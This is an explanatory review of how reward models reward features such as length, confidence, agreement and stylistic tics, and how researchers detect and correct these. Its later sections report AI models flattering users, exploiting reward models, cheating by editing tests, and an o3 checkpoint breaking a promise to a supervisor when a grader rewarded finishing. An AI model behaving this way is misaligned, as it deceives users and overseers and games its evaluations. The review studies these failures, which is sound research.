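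Stated confidence needed a more careful test, so the team added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to the correct answer and recorded which version each reward model scored highest. They then measured the correlation between that confidence level and whether the reward model had picked the right answer unaided. A higher correlation means better calibration.

| Reward model | No edit | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
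|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa (older) | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Complete removal doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B and cut it by almost two thirds for Skywork-Llama-8B. Skywork-Llama-8B's preference for confident answers evidently contained information about correctness, which the edit removed along with the bias. In this case, a developer therefore has to choose how strong to make the edit, using questions with known answers.

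Reward models also favoured answers in particular positions in a list, and the edit clearly reduced this bias in three of the five models. Removing the length, position and uncertainty directions together lowered general accuracy on RewardBench2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues call this accuracy no worse than the original, but their test allowed a loss of up to 5 percentage points, which is roughly the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard.

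The correction did not cleanly remove sycophancy. The team used only questions that the reward models could answer correctly on their own, then added the user's suggested answer to the prompt. The reward models favoured this suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time when it was wrong, and between 60% and 99.6% of the time when it was right. Removing a direction for agreement could not lower the first rate without lowering the second or causing other losses. This makes sense because a single direction for agreement can't separate agreeing with a correct user, which gives a correct answer, from agreeing with a mistaken one.

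The reward models also favoured or penalised answers that resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. Fein and colleagues expect this bias to be hard to correct as well, because style is mixed up with content. They didn't train policies on the edited rewards, so these results concern the reward models and, for length, best-of-n selection.

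### Published corrections under optimisation

Lamparth and colleagues compared Fein's length edit with Huang and colleagues' 2025 correction, which fits a smooth curve of reward against length over a large set of answers and subtracts the curve from the scores. They drew 64 answers to each prompt from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and used five reward models to pick the best, with and without each correction.

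Huang's correction almost eliminated the overall correlation between length and reward on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. The correlation's average size fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But it grew slightly among responses to the same prompt, which is the group best-of-n selects from.

| Measure | No correction | Huang's correction | Fein's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of the within-prompt correlation, AlpacaEval | 0.103 | 0.116 | 0.035 |
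| Average size of the within-prompt correlation, school maths | 0.076 | 0.096 | 0.007 |
| Accuracy of the selected answer, school maths | 62.1% | 61.2% | 62.8% |
| Length-controlled win rate over no correction, AlpacaEval | 50% by definition | 48.2% to 51.2% | 46.2% to 54.4% |

A curve fitted across many prompts doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of questions that attract both long answers and high scores, so subtracting it can overcorrect within a prompt. With Huang's correction, three of the four newer reward models switched from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones on AlpacaEval. On school maths, all four ended up favouring longer answers, more strongly than any of them had favoured either longer or shorter answers before the correction.

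The effects on quality were small. Huang's correction significantly lowered the win rate for two reward models and raised it for two. Fein's raised it for four and lowered it for one, and all of its average gain in maths accuracy came from the older model. Fein and Lamparth co-wrote both papers, so they were testing their own method against a competitor, and they didn't tune the competitor's settings. The comparison shows that a correction can pass its own test and still fail under selection, but it isn't strong evidence that one method is better in general.

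They also surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward biases. True quality fell in at least one setting for five of them, although for two of these, Huang's and Fein's methods, the evidence came from the new tests. In one of the others, Bu and colleagues balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers in the training data. The resulting policy wrote 125 tokens on average, down from 198 before tuning. It lost 45% of comparisons with an uncorrected policy and won 25%.

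Another twelve works reported better answers after tuning, but didn't measure enough untargeted features to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen didn't isolate the correction's effect on answer quality. None of the 30 measured how confident the tuned policy sounded. This gap in the evidence doesn't mean that all 30 corrections failed, and several of the twelve may well have worked.

### The smallest penalty that stops a rise

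Shapira and colleagues derive how large a penalty on agreement needs to be. Their aim is to stop tuning from making the policy agree with false beliefs more often than the base policy does, while changing the result of tuning as little as possible. Among all policies that meet this condition, they look for the one with the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary tuned policy. The solution is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward of every agreeing answer:

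penalty = max(0, β log(m₁ / m₀)).

Here m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over the base policy's agreeing answers to a prompt, and m₀ is the same average over its corrections. If m₁ is no larger than m₀, tuning won't increase agreement and the penalty is zero.

Suppose a fifth of the base policy's answers agree with the user's mistake. Half of these score 0 and half score 2, while every correction scores 1. Agreement and correction then have the same average reward, but agreement still rises, because half of the agreeing answers score higher than every correction.

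| β | Agreement without a penalty | Smallest penalty that keeps agreement at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.1% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 22.0% | 0.24 |
| 1 | 27.8% | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 48.5% | 0.66 |

At β = 1, m₁ is (e⁰ + e²)/2 = 4.19 and m₀ is e¹ = 2.72, so the penalty is log(1.54) = 0.43. A penalty of 1 would reduce agreement to 12%. The right penalty also depends on the optimisation pressure. If the developer kept the penalty at 0.43 and lowered β to 0.5, agreement would rise to 28%.

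The penalty lowers the reward for every agreeing answer by the same amount, so it changes the balance between agreeing answers and corrections but not the relative probabilities within either group. Features that differ between the groups, such as warmth or length, will still shift relative to ordinary tuning, so even the smallest penalty in terms of KL can have side effects.

To use the formula, a developer must know which prompts contain a false belief and have a detector for agreement. Prompts with known answers meet the first requirement during training. Detecting agreement is harder because it can be implicit, and a policy optimised against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. The averages m₁ and m₀ are also hard to estimate under strong optimisation pressure, when a few high-scoring answers dominate them.

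A separate penalty for each prompt would take substantial resources and might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. It keeps average agreement at its starting level, but agreement can still rise on some prompts and fall on others.

They did not train a policy with either version. As support for the single penalty, they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted a measure of sycophancy based on a reward model's activations. This made the feedback selected by best-of-n less sycophantic. Papadatos and Freedman did not measure the quality of the selected answers, so their result is compatible with Fein and colleagues' finding that suppressing agreement also suppresses helpful agreement.

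### Setting a target for each part of the reward

A penalty applies from the start of training, even if the feature is useful at first and becomes harmful only later. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) instead find the level at which each component of a reward stops being useful, which they call the *proxy point*, and train the policy to reach that level without going past it.

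The policy was GPT-2, which wrote the next line of an everyday conversation. One component of the reward compared the wording of GPT-2's line with that of the line a person had written. The other checked whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. The reference score averaged other automatic measures of language quality and variety. When the team trained on either component alone, the reference score rose at first, then fell while that component kept increasing.

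The two proxy points depend on each other because the components are correlated. The team fitted a surface to the reference score as a function of both components and used its highest point to set the targets. These targets gave better results than targets found for each component separately.

Each component's weight adjusts automatically during training. If the target is 0.50 and the current average is 0.45, the weight increases. If the average reaches 0.53, the weight decreases, and it can become negative, which turns the component into a penalty. Apart from meeting the targets, the policy is trained only to stay close to the base policy. Once the targets are met, pushing the components further doesn't improve the training objective, so this method should shift less optimisation pressure onto other features than a length penalty does.

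This version had the highest reference score at the end of training and held up better than ordinary PPO when the team trained for three times as long. A version that required each component to reach at least its target did nearly as well, though the intent score drifted above its target. Maximising the total reward with a cap on each component worked less well, which the team attributes to unstable training. Targets 10% too low limited the improvement, and targets 10% too high led to overoptimisation.

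The comparison with PPO was reasonably fair, because the team used ten runs to choose PPO's fixed weights and ten to find the proxy points. However, the team judged the results with the same reference score it had used to set the targets, and that score consisted of automatic measures. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would have preferred the answers.

Moskovitz and colleagues also tried adjusting the targets during a single run, checking the reference score at intervals and moving towards better combinations. This worked well and needed much less computation. But there were only two components and a narrow range of feasible targets, so the search may have started close to a good answer. Finding good targets for a rubric with 30 criteria would be much harder.

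*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the method to a learned reward model, using a gold model to find the proxy point. It also limits the weights differently, because under the original scheme they stayed high for too long after the policy met its target.

All these versions need a reference score before or during training, so they are more demanding than a simple length penalty. If the reference score shares the reward's weakness, the developer will set the target too high.

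## How are features found and scored, and what gets missed?

Researchers can measure how response length changes during optimisation by counting words, but measuring flattery or factual accuracy requires a scorer, which makes mistakes. Changes in features that nobody thought to track go unmeasured. Researchers obtain features in four main ways.

| Source of the features | Usual check | Typical failure |
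|---|---|---|
| People write a list and a prompted language model rates each item | Compare the ratings with those of people or another model | Ratings overlap, reach the top of the scale or repeat the reward's mistakes |
| A program counts words or patterns | Read a sample of the matches | Paraphrases go uncounted and harmless uses are included |
| An algorithm finds them in preference data | Test each description on new pairs of answers | Rare features, and those that never differed between the answers compared, don't appear |
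| Researchers read them from a network's activations | Remove the feature and see what changes | The name covers only part of what activates the feature |

### Asking a language model for ratings

Go and colleagues obtained their 13 curves in the first way. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, used similar labels to measure how a reward model's score depends on each feature. GPT-4 Turbo gave every answer in HH-RLHF's 160,800 pairs a yes or no on 19 features. Two of them, helpfulness and harmlessness, are what the dataset should teach. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, are things a reward model might learn by accident. The team then fitted

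score = α + β₁f₁ + … + β₁₉f₁₉,

where each f is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if not, and α is a separate constant for each pair, so that the comparison is between answers to the same prompt. They call β the *feature imprint*.

They fitted this to a small open reward model before and after it was trained on HH-RLHF. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, so after training a harmless answer scored about two points more than a harmful one with otherwise identical labels. Scores ran from −8.5 to 6.2. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Both fits used the same labels, so labelling errors are unlikely to explain the changes. Like Go's weights, an imprint measures a feature's effect on the score with the other features held fixed, and it doesn't predict which way the feature will move under optimisation.

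When features overlap, the imprints of individual features are unreliable. Revel and colleagues dropped any feature whose variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), was above 5, where R² is the share of the feature's variation that the other features explain. This cutoff is standard but lenient, because two features can pass with a correlation as high as 0.89. Go's ratings for readability and ease of understanding would give a factor of only 2.1, yet they overlapped enough to make the weight on readability hard to interpret. Merging such features or reporting their joint effect would be safer.

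Coarse labels often fail to distinguish between two answers. In 73% of pairs, GPT-4 Turbo gave both answers the same labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Those pairs contain almost no information about the effect of either feature, so the estimates depend mostly on the other 27%. A ten-point scale has a similar problem when scores are already near the top, as Go's readability ratings were, because they have little room to rise. Asking which of two answers is more readable avoids this if the answers come from neighbouring checkpoints. If each checkpoint is compared with the base policy instead, the share of its answers judged more readable will eventually approach 100%.

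The scorer may also share the reward's errors. If so, a feature's score can rise with the reward even though the property itself has not changed. Revel and colleagues found a possible sign of this in GPT-4 Turbo, which agreed with people 86% of the time where the reward model had agreed with them both before and after training, but 34% of the time where the reward model had disagreed with them both times. They suggest that the two models share an interpretation of helpfulness and harmlessness that sometimes differs from people's.

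Careless human labels would produce almost the same pattern. Suppose people mislabel 20% of pairs, the two models each get 10% wrong, and all these errors are independent. The reward model would then agree with people 74% of the time, as it did in this experiment. GPT-4 Turbo would agree with people on 88% of the pairs where the reward model also agrees with them, and on 35% of the rest, even though the two models' errors are independent. Revel and colleagues found the two responses in many pairs hard to tell apart when they read them. Only a careful second round of human labels could distinguish between the two explanations.

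They also found that some labels depended on which model assigned them. In a separate test, they had another model rewrite about 1% of the pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning, and the reward model's agreement with people fell from 74% to 71%. Of the five features they checked, only changes in positive sentiment had a significant effect. For example, when the rejected answer became more positive, the odds that the reward model switched to it rose by about 12%. Eloquence, which had an imprint of 0.81, had no significant effect, but the rewritten sample may have been too small to detect one.

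### Counting with a program

When a program counts a feature, the count is the same every time and isn't affected by a reward model's errors. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a post on a web forum, reports that a preference model trained on HH-RLHF gave low scores to answers containing web addresses. A commenter searched the training data for "https://" and found it only in the rejected answer in 940 pairs and only in the preferred answer in 199. When just one answer in a pair had an address, that answer was therefore rejected 83% of the time. The pattern was much weaker for "I don't know", which appeared only in the rejected answer in 230 pairs and only in the preferred answer in 165.

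These counts took very little work and probably explain where the preference model's dislike of web addresses came from. But searching for a string is often a poor way to detect a property. A search for "I don't know" misses "I'm not certain" and counts stories in which a character says "I don't know". Someone also has to think of the string to search for, unless the program counts every word.

### Finding features in preference data

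Movva, Milli and colleagues found features without choosing them in advance in *What's in My Human Feedback?* (2026). They converted both answers in each pair into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, subtracted one embedding from the other, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts a list of hard-to-interpret numbers into a set of features, then reconstructs the numbers from those features. Only a few features can be active (nonzero) for any one input, so each one tends to correspond to something a person can recognise.

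*The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) describes the usual design, which has more features than original numbers. Movva and colleagues used only 32 features per dataset, with about four active for each pair, because larger sets were more repetitive and harder to interpret. GPT-5 looked at five pairs that strongly activated a feature and described the difference between the answers. A smaller model then used the description to judge which answer in each of 300 new pairs had more of the feature. The team kept the description only if these judgements correlated significantly with the feature's activity. They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, with length held fixed.

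In HH-RLHF, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered a response's win rate by 14 percentage points. On LMArena, a website where users vote between two models' answers, refusing a request lowered the win rate by 31 points, while headings, lists and bold text raised it by 19. In a third dataset, Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered the win rate by 34 points, although three quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. The examples suggest that sustainability was irrelevant to what users had asked. A reward model could still learn to penalise it even where it is relevant. Developers can look for such features before training a policy.

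The features capture much of what people respond to. Of the written explanations some annotators gave for their choices, 60% matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for random inactive features. Predictions based on the features improved on guessing by about two thirds as much as an ordinary reward model's did. The team also reversed the labels on the 1,000 LMArena pairs that most strongly activated the refusal feature and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on a safety benchmark was 46.2%, compared with 8.9% before the labels were reversed and 25% for guessing, with no clear loss elsewhere.

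The listed features don't account for the remaining third of the predictable signal. The team also left out questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to encode correctness, so the method can't produce a curve for accuracy. The autoencoder can find a feature only if that feature differs between the two answers in a reasonable number of pairs. The rarest feature that Movva and colleagues highlight appears in 4% of pairs. A strongly optimised policy may also write answers unlike any in the preference data.

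### Reading features from a network

The forum post on preference models applied sparse autoencoders to the activations of a model with about 7 billion parameters. This produced 32,000 features at each of six layers, too many to test one by one. The team used a fast approximation to pick the 300 that seemed to affect the reward most, then removed each of these and recomputed the reward. Removing a feature for "I don't know", for instance, raised one answer's score from 4.79 to 6.02.

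Other features raised the reward for politeness and for deferring to the user. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct statement about the capital of France increased its score, as did adding an exchange in which the assistant admitted being wrong and told the user they were right. These tests are stronger evidence than a regression because the team changed the text or the activations and observed the effect, but removing the relevant features usually closed only part of the gap in reward. The team searched only the 2,000 pairs with the largest score differences and tested short prompts. A commenter asked whether reading high-scoring answers and editing them by hand would have found the same things. The post has no such comparison, so we don't know how much the autoencoders added.

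*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model itself. GPT-4o names each feature from the texts that activate it, and the researchers sort features by whether their activity correlates with human preference. A name like "ethical considerations" is only a short summary of those texts, so it needs testing on new ones.

A simpler approach measures a trait along a single direction in the activations, which researchers find by comparing answers with and without the trait, as Fein and colleagues did for length. Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025) automated this for character traits such as sycophancy and, according to *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026), linked shifts along these directions to behaviour changes caused by training. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) scores an answer by averaging the activations over the answer's words and computing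 how far the average points in the trait's direction. It also has a language model rate the trait from 0 to 100, and records what the policy does, such as how much money it shares in a game. If the activation score for generosity rises but the amount shared doesn't change, the direction may be measuring talk about generosity.

Following a trait through training raises a further difficulty, because training changes the network as well as its answers, and either change can move the score. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) handles this by having the original model read both sets of answers:

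shift = average[(a₀(new answer) − a₀(old answer))·v] / SD[a₀(old answer)·v].

Here a₀ is the original model's activations, v is the trait direction and SD is the standard deviation. If old answers average 10 along the direction with a standard deviation of 2, and new answers average 14.8, the shift is +2.4. A policy fine-tuned on human answers shifted by 2.4 standard deviations towards impoliteness, 2.1 towards apathy and 1.5 towards "evil". The paper warns that these names are working labels, not independent psychological assessments. For example, fine-tuning on blunt human advice that contains no malice could plausibly move a policy towards "evil".

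Once a trait direction exists, applying it at every checkpoint takes little compute and doesn't require a judge. But like a list of ratings, it covers only traits that somebody chose. The three cases below involve features that began to rise while the developers were not tracking them.

### GPT-4o's flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

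The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In an earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

OpenAI's guidelines discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk of it in GPT-4o, but none of the tests that decided whether to release an update measured it. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

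The user trial was a weak check because one of its measures, thumbs ratings, was also part of the reward. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, flattery will raise both the reward and the trial's ratings. Longer-term satisfaction would have been more independent of the reward, but would have taken too long to measure before a quick release.

Running a sycophancy test on the model before and after the update would have been the most direct check. Sharma and colleagues had published suitable tests in 2023, including one for biased feedback. Those tests might have missed the encouragement of anger and rash decisions, which involve no factual claim. To check for that, a tester could describe the same quarrel from each side and see whether the model supports whoever is speaking. The tester needs to use the final combined model, since changes that looked harmless separately caused the problem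 together.

### Apologies

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy began to apologise persistently, its reward became inflated and the training run collapsed.

Counting words such as "sorry" and "apologise" at each checkpoint would have shown the rise early, if anyone had thought to count them. Adding an unneeded apology to a good answer could have revealed the weakness before training began, because the edit should not raise the answer's score. The forum post's search of a preference model found features for thanking the user and admitting error, so this kind of search can identify features to check without guessing.

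Huang and colleagues also looked for signs of exploitation in the policy's activations. For each of 100 prompts, they sorted answers by hand into eight that exploited the reward and eight normal ones. Similarity between activations averaged 0.67 among the exploiting answers, 0.75 among the normal ones and 0.45 between the groups. A monitor might therefore detect a new kind of answer without identifying what it contains. The experiment doesn't establish this, because people had already identified the bad answers, and a useful new kind of answer might differ just as much from the normal ones.

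Loss of variety is another possible sign of reward hacking. The team found that answers to the same prompt became more alike late in training and that the reward model often scored them almost equally. A policy that has settled on one good format would show a similar pattern, so someone would still have to read the answers to tell the two cases apart.

### Goblins

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. These increases didn't seem alarming, and OpenAI found the cause only after a larger rise with GPT-5.4.

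The creatures were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could choose. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward for playful, nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets the team examined, that reward tended to score outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs for the same task without them. The covariance rule predicts that such words will become more common when the reward favours them in this same-task comparison.

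During training, the words also became more common in answers written without the Nerdy prompt, where the reward had never applied, and by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI attributes this to transfer between the two settings. It says later training could reinforce the effect, because developers reuse some of a model's answers as examples to imitate, and those examples contained the creatures. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had already begun training, and it used the words even more than GPT-5.4 had.

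OpenAI's first check covered two words because one researcher had happened to notice them. A program could instead count every word in the answers of successive versions and list the largest changes, but this takes a lot of text. If "goblin" originally appeared in one answer in 10,000, a 175% rise would mean about 27 mentions instead of 10 in 100,000 answers from each version. That could easily be chance when the program is checking 50,000 words. With 400,000 answers, the count would rise from 40 to 110, which is very unlikely to be chance. If the Nerdy personality used the word 27 times as often as ChatGPT overall, about 15,000 answers from that personality would be enough. Counting separately for each personality would also have helped to identify the cause.

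Word counts treat each creature's name as a separate feature. OpenAI later found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics too, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A sparse autoencoder might group the creature tics as one habit. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* used autoencoder features to compare the outputs of different models and found, for example, that Grok 4 states its assumptions more carefully than other leading models. Applied to two versions of the same model, this method could list the features that changed most, though detecting a rare habit might still require a large sample.

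OpenAI could also have run its reward comparison on every common word before training, instead of on two words afterwards. That would have flagged the creature words while they were still rare, but also many words that belong in a playful answer, and a person would have had to decide which were a problem. OpenAI considered a single "little goblin" harmless or even charming, and it published no measure of whether answers containing one were worse.

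## Do feature curves explain why a tuned model answers as it does?

Someone who asks why a chat model gave a particular answer might want to know why the reward scored it above another answer, why tuning made similar answers more common, or what happened inside the model as it wrote. When the reward is a weighted sum of feature ratings, the ratings can explain why one answer scored higher. They only partly explain why tuning made similar answers more common, and they provide very little information about what happened inside the model.

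### Why the reward prefers one answer

Go and colleagues published GPT-3.5's ratings of two answers to a question about what a person can create with Java. One answer describes Java as a language for making applications that run on a computer, and the other is "Robots". In their compositional preference model, each feature's contribution to the reward gap between two answers is the difference in their standardised ratings multiplied by the feature's weight. The weights used here are the GPT-3.5 weights for HH-RLHF.

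| Feature | Gap in points (1–10 scale) | Gap in standard deviations | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 8 | 2.259 | 0.187 | 0.42 |
| Sufficient detail | 2 | 0.988 | 0.235 | 0.23 |
| Helpfulness | 2 | 0.700 | 0.246 | 0.17 |
| Attention to context | 5 | 2.356 | 0.043 | 0.10 |
| Readability | 0 | 0 | 0.184 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 0.93, which gives the longer answer a 72% chance of winning the comparison. Helpfulness has the largest weight but makes only the third-largest contribution, because the two answers differ by only two points on it. The paper's example omits the other nine features. Their weights total 0.52 if we ignore the signs, so a difference of one standard deviation on each could move this total by up to 0.52 in either direction.

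The arithmetic is exact, but the largest contribution comes from a doubtful rating. The paper's published scores for factual accuracy span nine equal steps, so the lowest must be a 1 and the highest a 10, which puts "Robots" at 2. But people do program robots in Java, and even the false account of who painted the Mona Lisa got a 5. If GPT-3.5 had given "Robots" a 10, the gap in reward would have been 0.51 and the longer answer would have had a 62% chance of winning. A reader of the table would probably conclude that "Robots" lost mainly because it was false, but GPT-3.5 may have rated it low on almost every feature because it was only one word.

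The overlap between features causes a further problem. Across the 14 answers with published ratings, helpfulness and factual accuracy have a correlation of 0.95. If the overlap was anywhere near as strong in the human comparisons, the regression had little basis for dividing the two features' combined weight of 0.43. They contribute 0.59 to the Java comparison. With all the weight on helpfulness they would contribute 0.30, and with all of it on factual accuracy, 0.98. The division hardly matters for most pairs, where the two ratings rise and fall together, but it matters a lot for unusual pairs like this one. (These 14 answers are examples that the team picked, so the overlap in the training data may well be smaller.)

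A breakdown like this also explains less about the policy than it seems to. Under best-of-n, it can explain why the user saw one candidate instead of another, but not why the base policy wrote either of them. After reinforcement learning, the tuned policy answers users without using the preference model, so the breakdown describes what training would have encouraged.

### Why the policy changed

A feature curve shows that the policy changed, but it can hide changes that cancel out across prompts. Shapira and colleagues, for example, found that agreement rose on some prompts and fell on others. Plotting a separate curve for each type of prompt reveals such changes, but only if one knows which types to separate.

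An average can also stay the same while the answers become less consistent. If every answer rates 6 for readability before tuning, and half rate 3 and half rate 9 afterwards, the average is still 6, but half the users now get answers that are hard to read. The covariance rule applies to any measurable property of an answer, so researchers can plot the share of answers that rate below 4 as easily as the average. That share is more useful for features such as safety, where a few very bad answers matter more than many slightly better ones.

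Correlated features are harder to deal with, because a curve doesn't show whether a feature earned the reward or merely accompanied something that did. Biologists face the same difficulty when they study how selection changes a species. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, apply a formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, to each step of training:

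change in average feature = Cov(ω, s).

Here s is the amount of the feature in an answer, and ω is the answer's probability after the step divided by its probability before. Suppose 25% of answers agree with the user and a step makes each of them 20% more likely. Agreement then rises to 30%, and the covariance is 0.05. The covariance rule for the ideal policy is the special case where ω = e^(r/β)/Z.

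Soubki and colleagues use the term *trait hitchhiking* for a feature rising or falling in this way when the reward doesn't target it. They first simulated a policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended only on quality, but they made one feature more or less common among the better answers. The feature rose when it correlated positively with quality and fell when it correlated negatively.

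They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included an answer supposedly suggested by another person, but the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. The suggestion was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. To measure sycophancy, the team compared how often the model chose a given wrong answer when the prompt suggested it and when the prompt suggested a different wrong answer. After 100 updates, models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion. The sum of the covariances over training closely matched the measured change in sycophancy.

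That close match is mainly a check on the sampling. The equation holds for any change in probabilities, whatever caused it, and ω can't be calculated until the step is over. It therefore shows that agreeing answers became more likely, but not why. In this experiment, the reason is probably that copying a suggestion that is right half the time earns an average reward of 0.5 without any arithmetic, and a model this small may not do much better by calculating. Copying was a way of earning reward, whereas the feature in the simulation had no effect on the reward. Both cases produce a positive covariance, so telling them apart requires editing one feature at a time.

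Explaining a shift also means finding its source in the training data. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels tracked the values expressed by Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, whose developer, the research institute Ai2, publishes its training data and intermediate checkpoints. Safety-related values became stronger during imitation training and weaker during direct preference optimisation. The team could predict the changes during preference optimisation from the preference data alone, before training on it, with a rank correlation of 0.74. They measured how far the activation differences in the data pointed along a direction for each value, much as researchers do with persona vectors.

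Such a prediction links the shift to the data more closely than a curve does, but the most direct test is to change part of the training and run it again. According to Ai2, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire did this with Olmo, changing one component of the pipeline at a time and comparing the results with the official checkpoints. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

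### Habit or reasoning about the grader

Even if researchers know exactly which part of training made a feature more common, they may not know how the tuned model produces it. Suppose a coding model now uses list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, in 70% of its programs. Training may have given it a fixed habit, or the model may predict what its grader (whatever scores its answers) is likely to reward and write that. The feature curve could be identical in both cases. The model's answers would differ between the two cases only if it received new information about the grader or inferred that there was no grader.

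Researchers call this dependence on the grader *reward-seeking*, which is easy to confuse with reward hacking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) separates them with two examples. A game-playing agent that earns points by spinning a boat in circles is hacking its reward without having any concept of a reward. A coding model that considers faking its test results, then decides against it because a grader would probably notice, is reward-seeking but not hacking. If many of a model's answers came from reasoning like this, the curve for faked results would fall and look like an improvement.

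*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test, developed at Apollo Research and OpenAI, for reward-seeking. The test changes what a model has learned about its grader and measures whether the model's behaviour changes too. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well, because models often suspect a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

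The team instead fine-tuned two copies of the same model on about 9,200 invented documents each, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops. In the other's, the preferences are the other way round. None of the documents was meant to show a model acting on these preferences, because a copy could then simply imitate it. Both copies then wrote programs for the same tasks, and the team calculated

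grader gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate in the second copy.

A model with a fixed habit would use comprehensions 70% of the time in both copies, so the gap would be zero. A model that follows its grader might use them 90% of the time in one copy and 20% in the other, a gap of 70 points.

The opposing preference is there to rule out the explanation that a model assumes different parties share the same preference. Models did this in early experiments, when the team taught them about only one party's preference. For instance, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured comprehensions, inferred that the leadership would approve, and began to use them.

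To check the method, the team trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gap always favoured the party that the version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The team thinks that this version had not learned its role well, which is plausible but makes a small gap hard to interpret. The team also checked the method on two models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research trained them on coding tasks. On short Python tasks, the average grader gap was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original.

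They then applied the method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of parties and two directions. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints, while its preferences between the other parties changed much less. The growth was clear on short Python tasks but uncertain on some others, including the more realistic programming exercises.

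The most striking result comes from a test of honesty, in which the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool and then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

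| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

(The log-odds of a rate p is log[p/(1 − p)]. Højmark and colleagues use it for coding style because a rate that starts near 0% or 100% has little room to move.)

The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time even before the team fine-tuned it on the documents. A feature curve would have shown this high rate, but not that it could fall to 9% once the model learned that the grader valued honesty. A second test, in which the model was pressured to falsify a report, gave a similar result.

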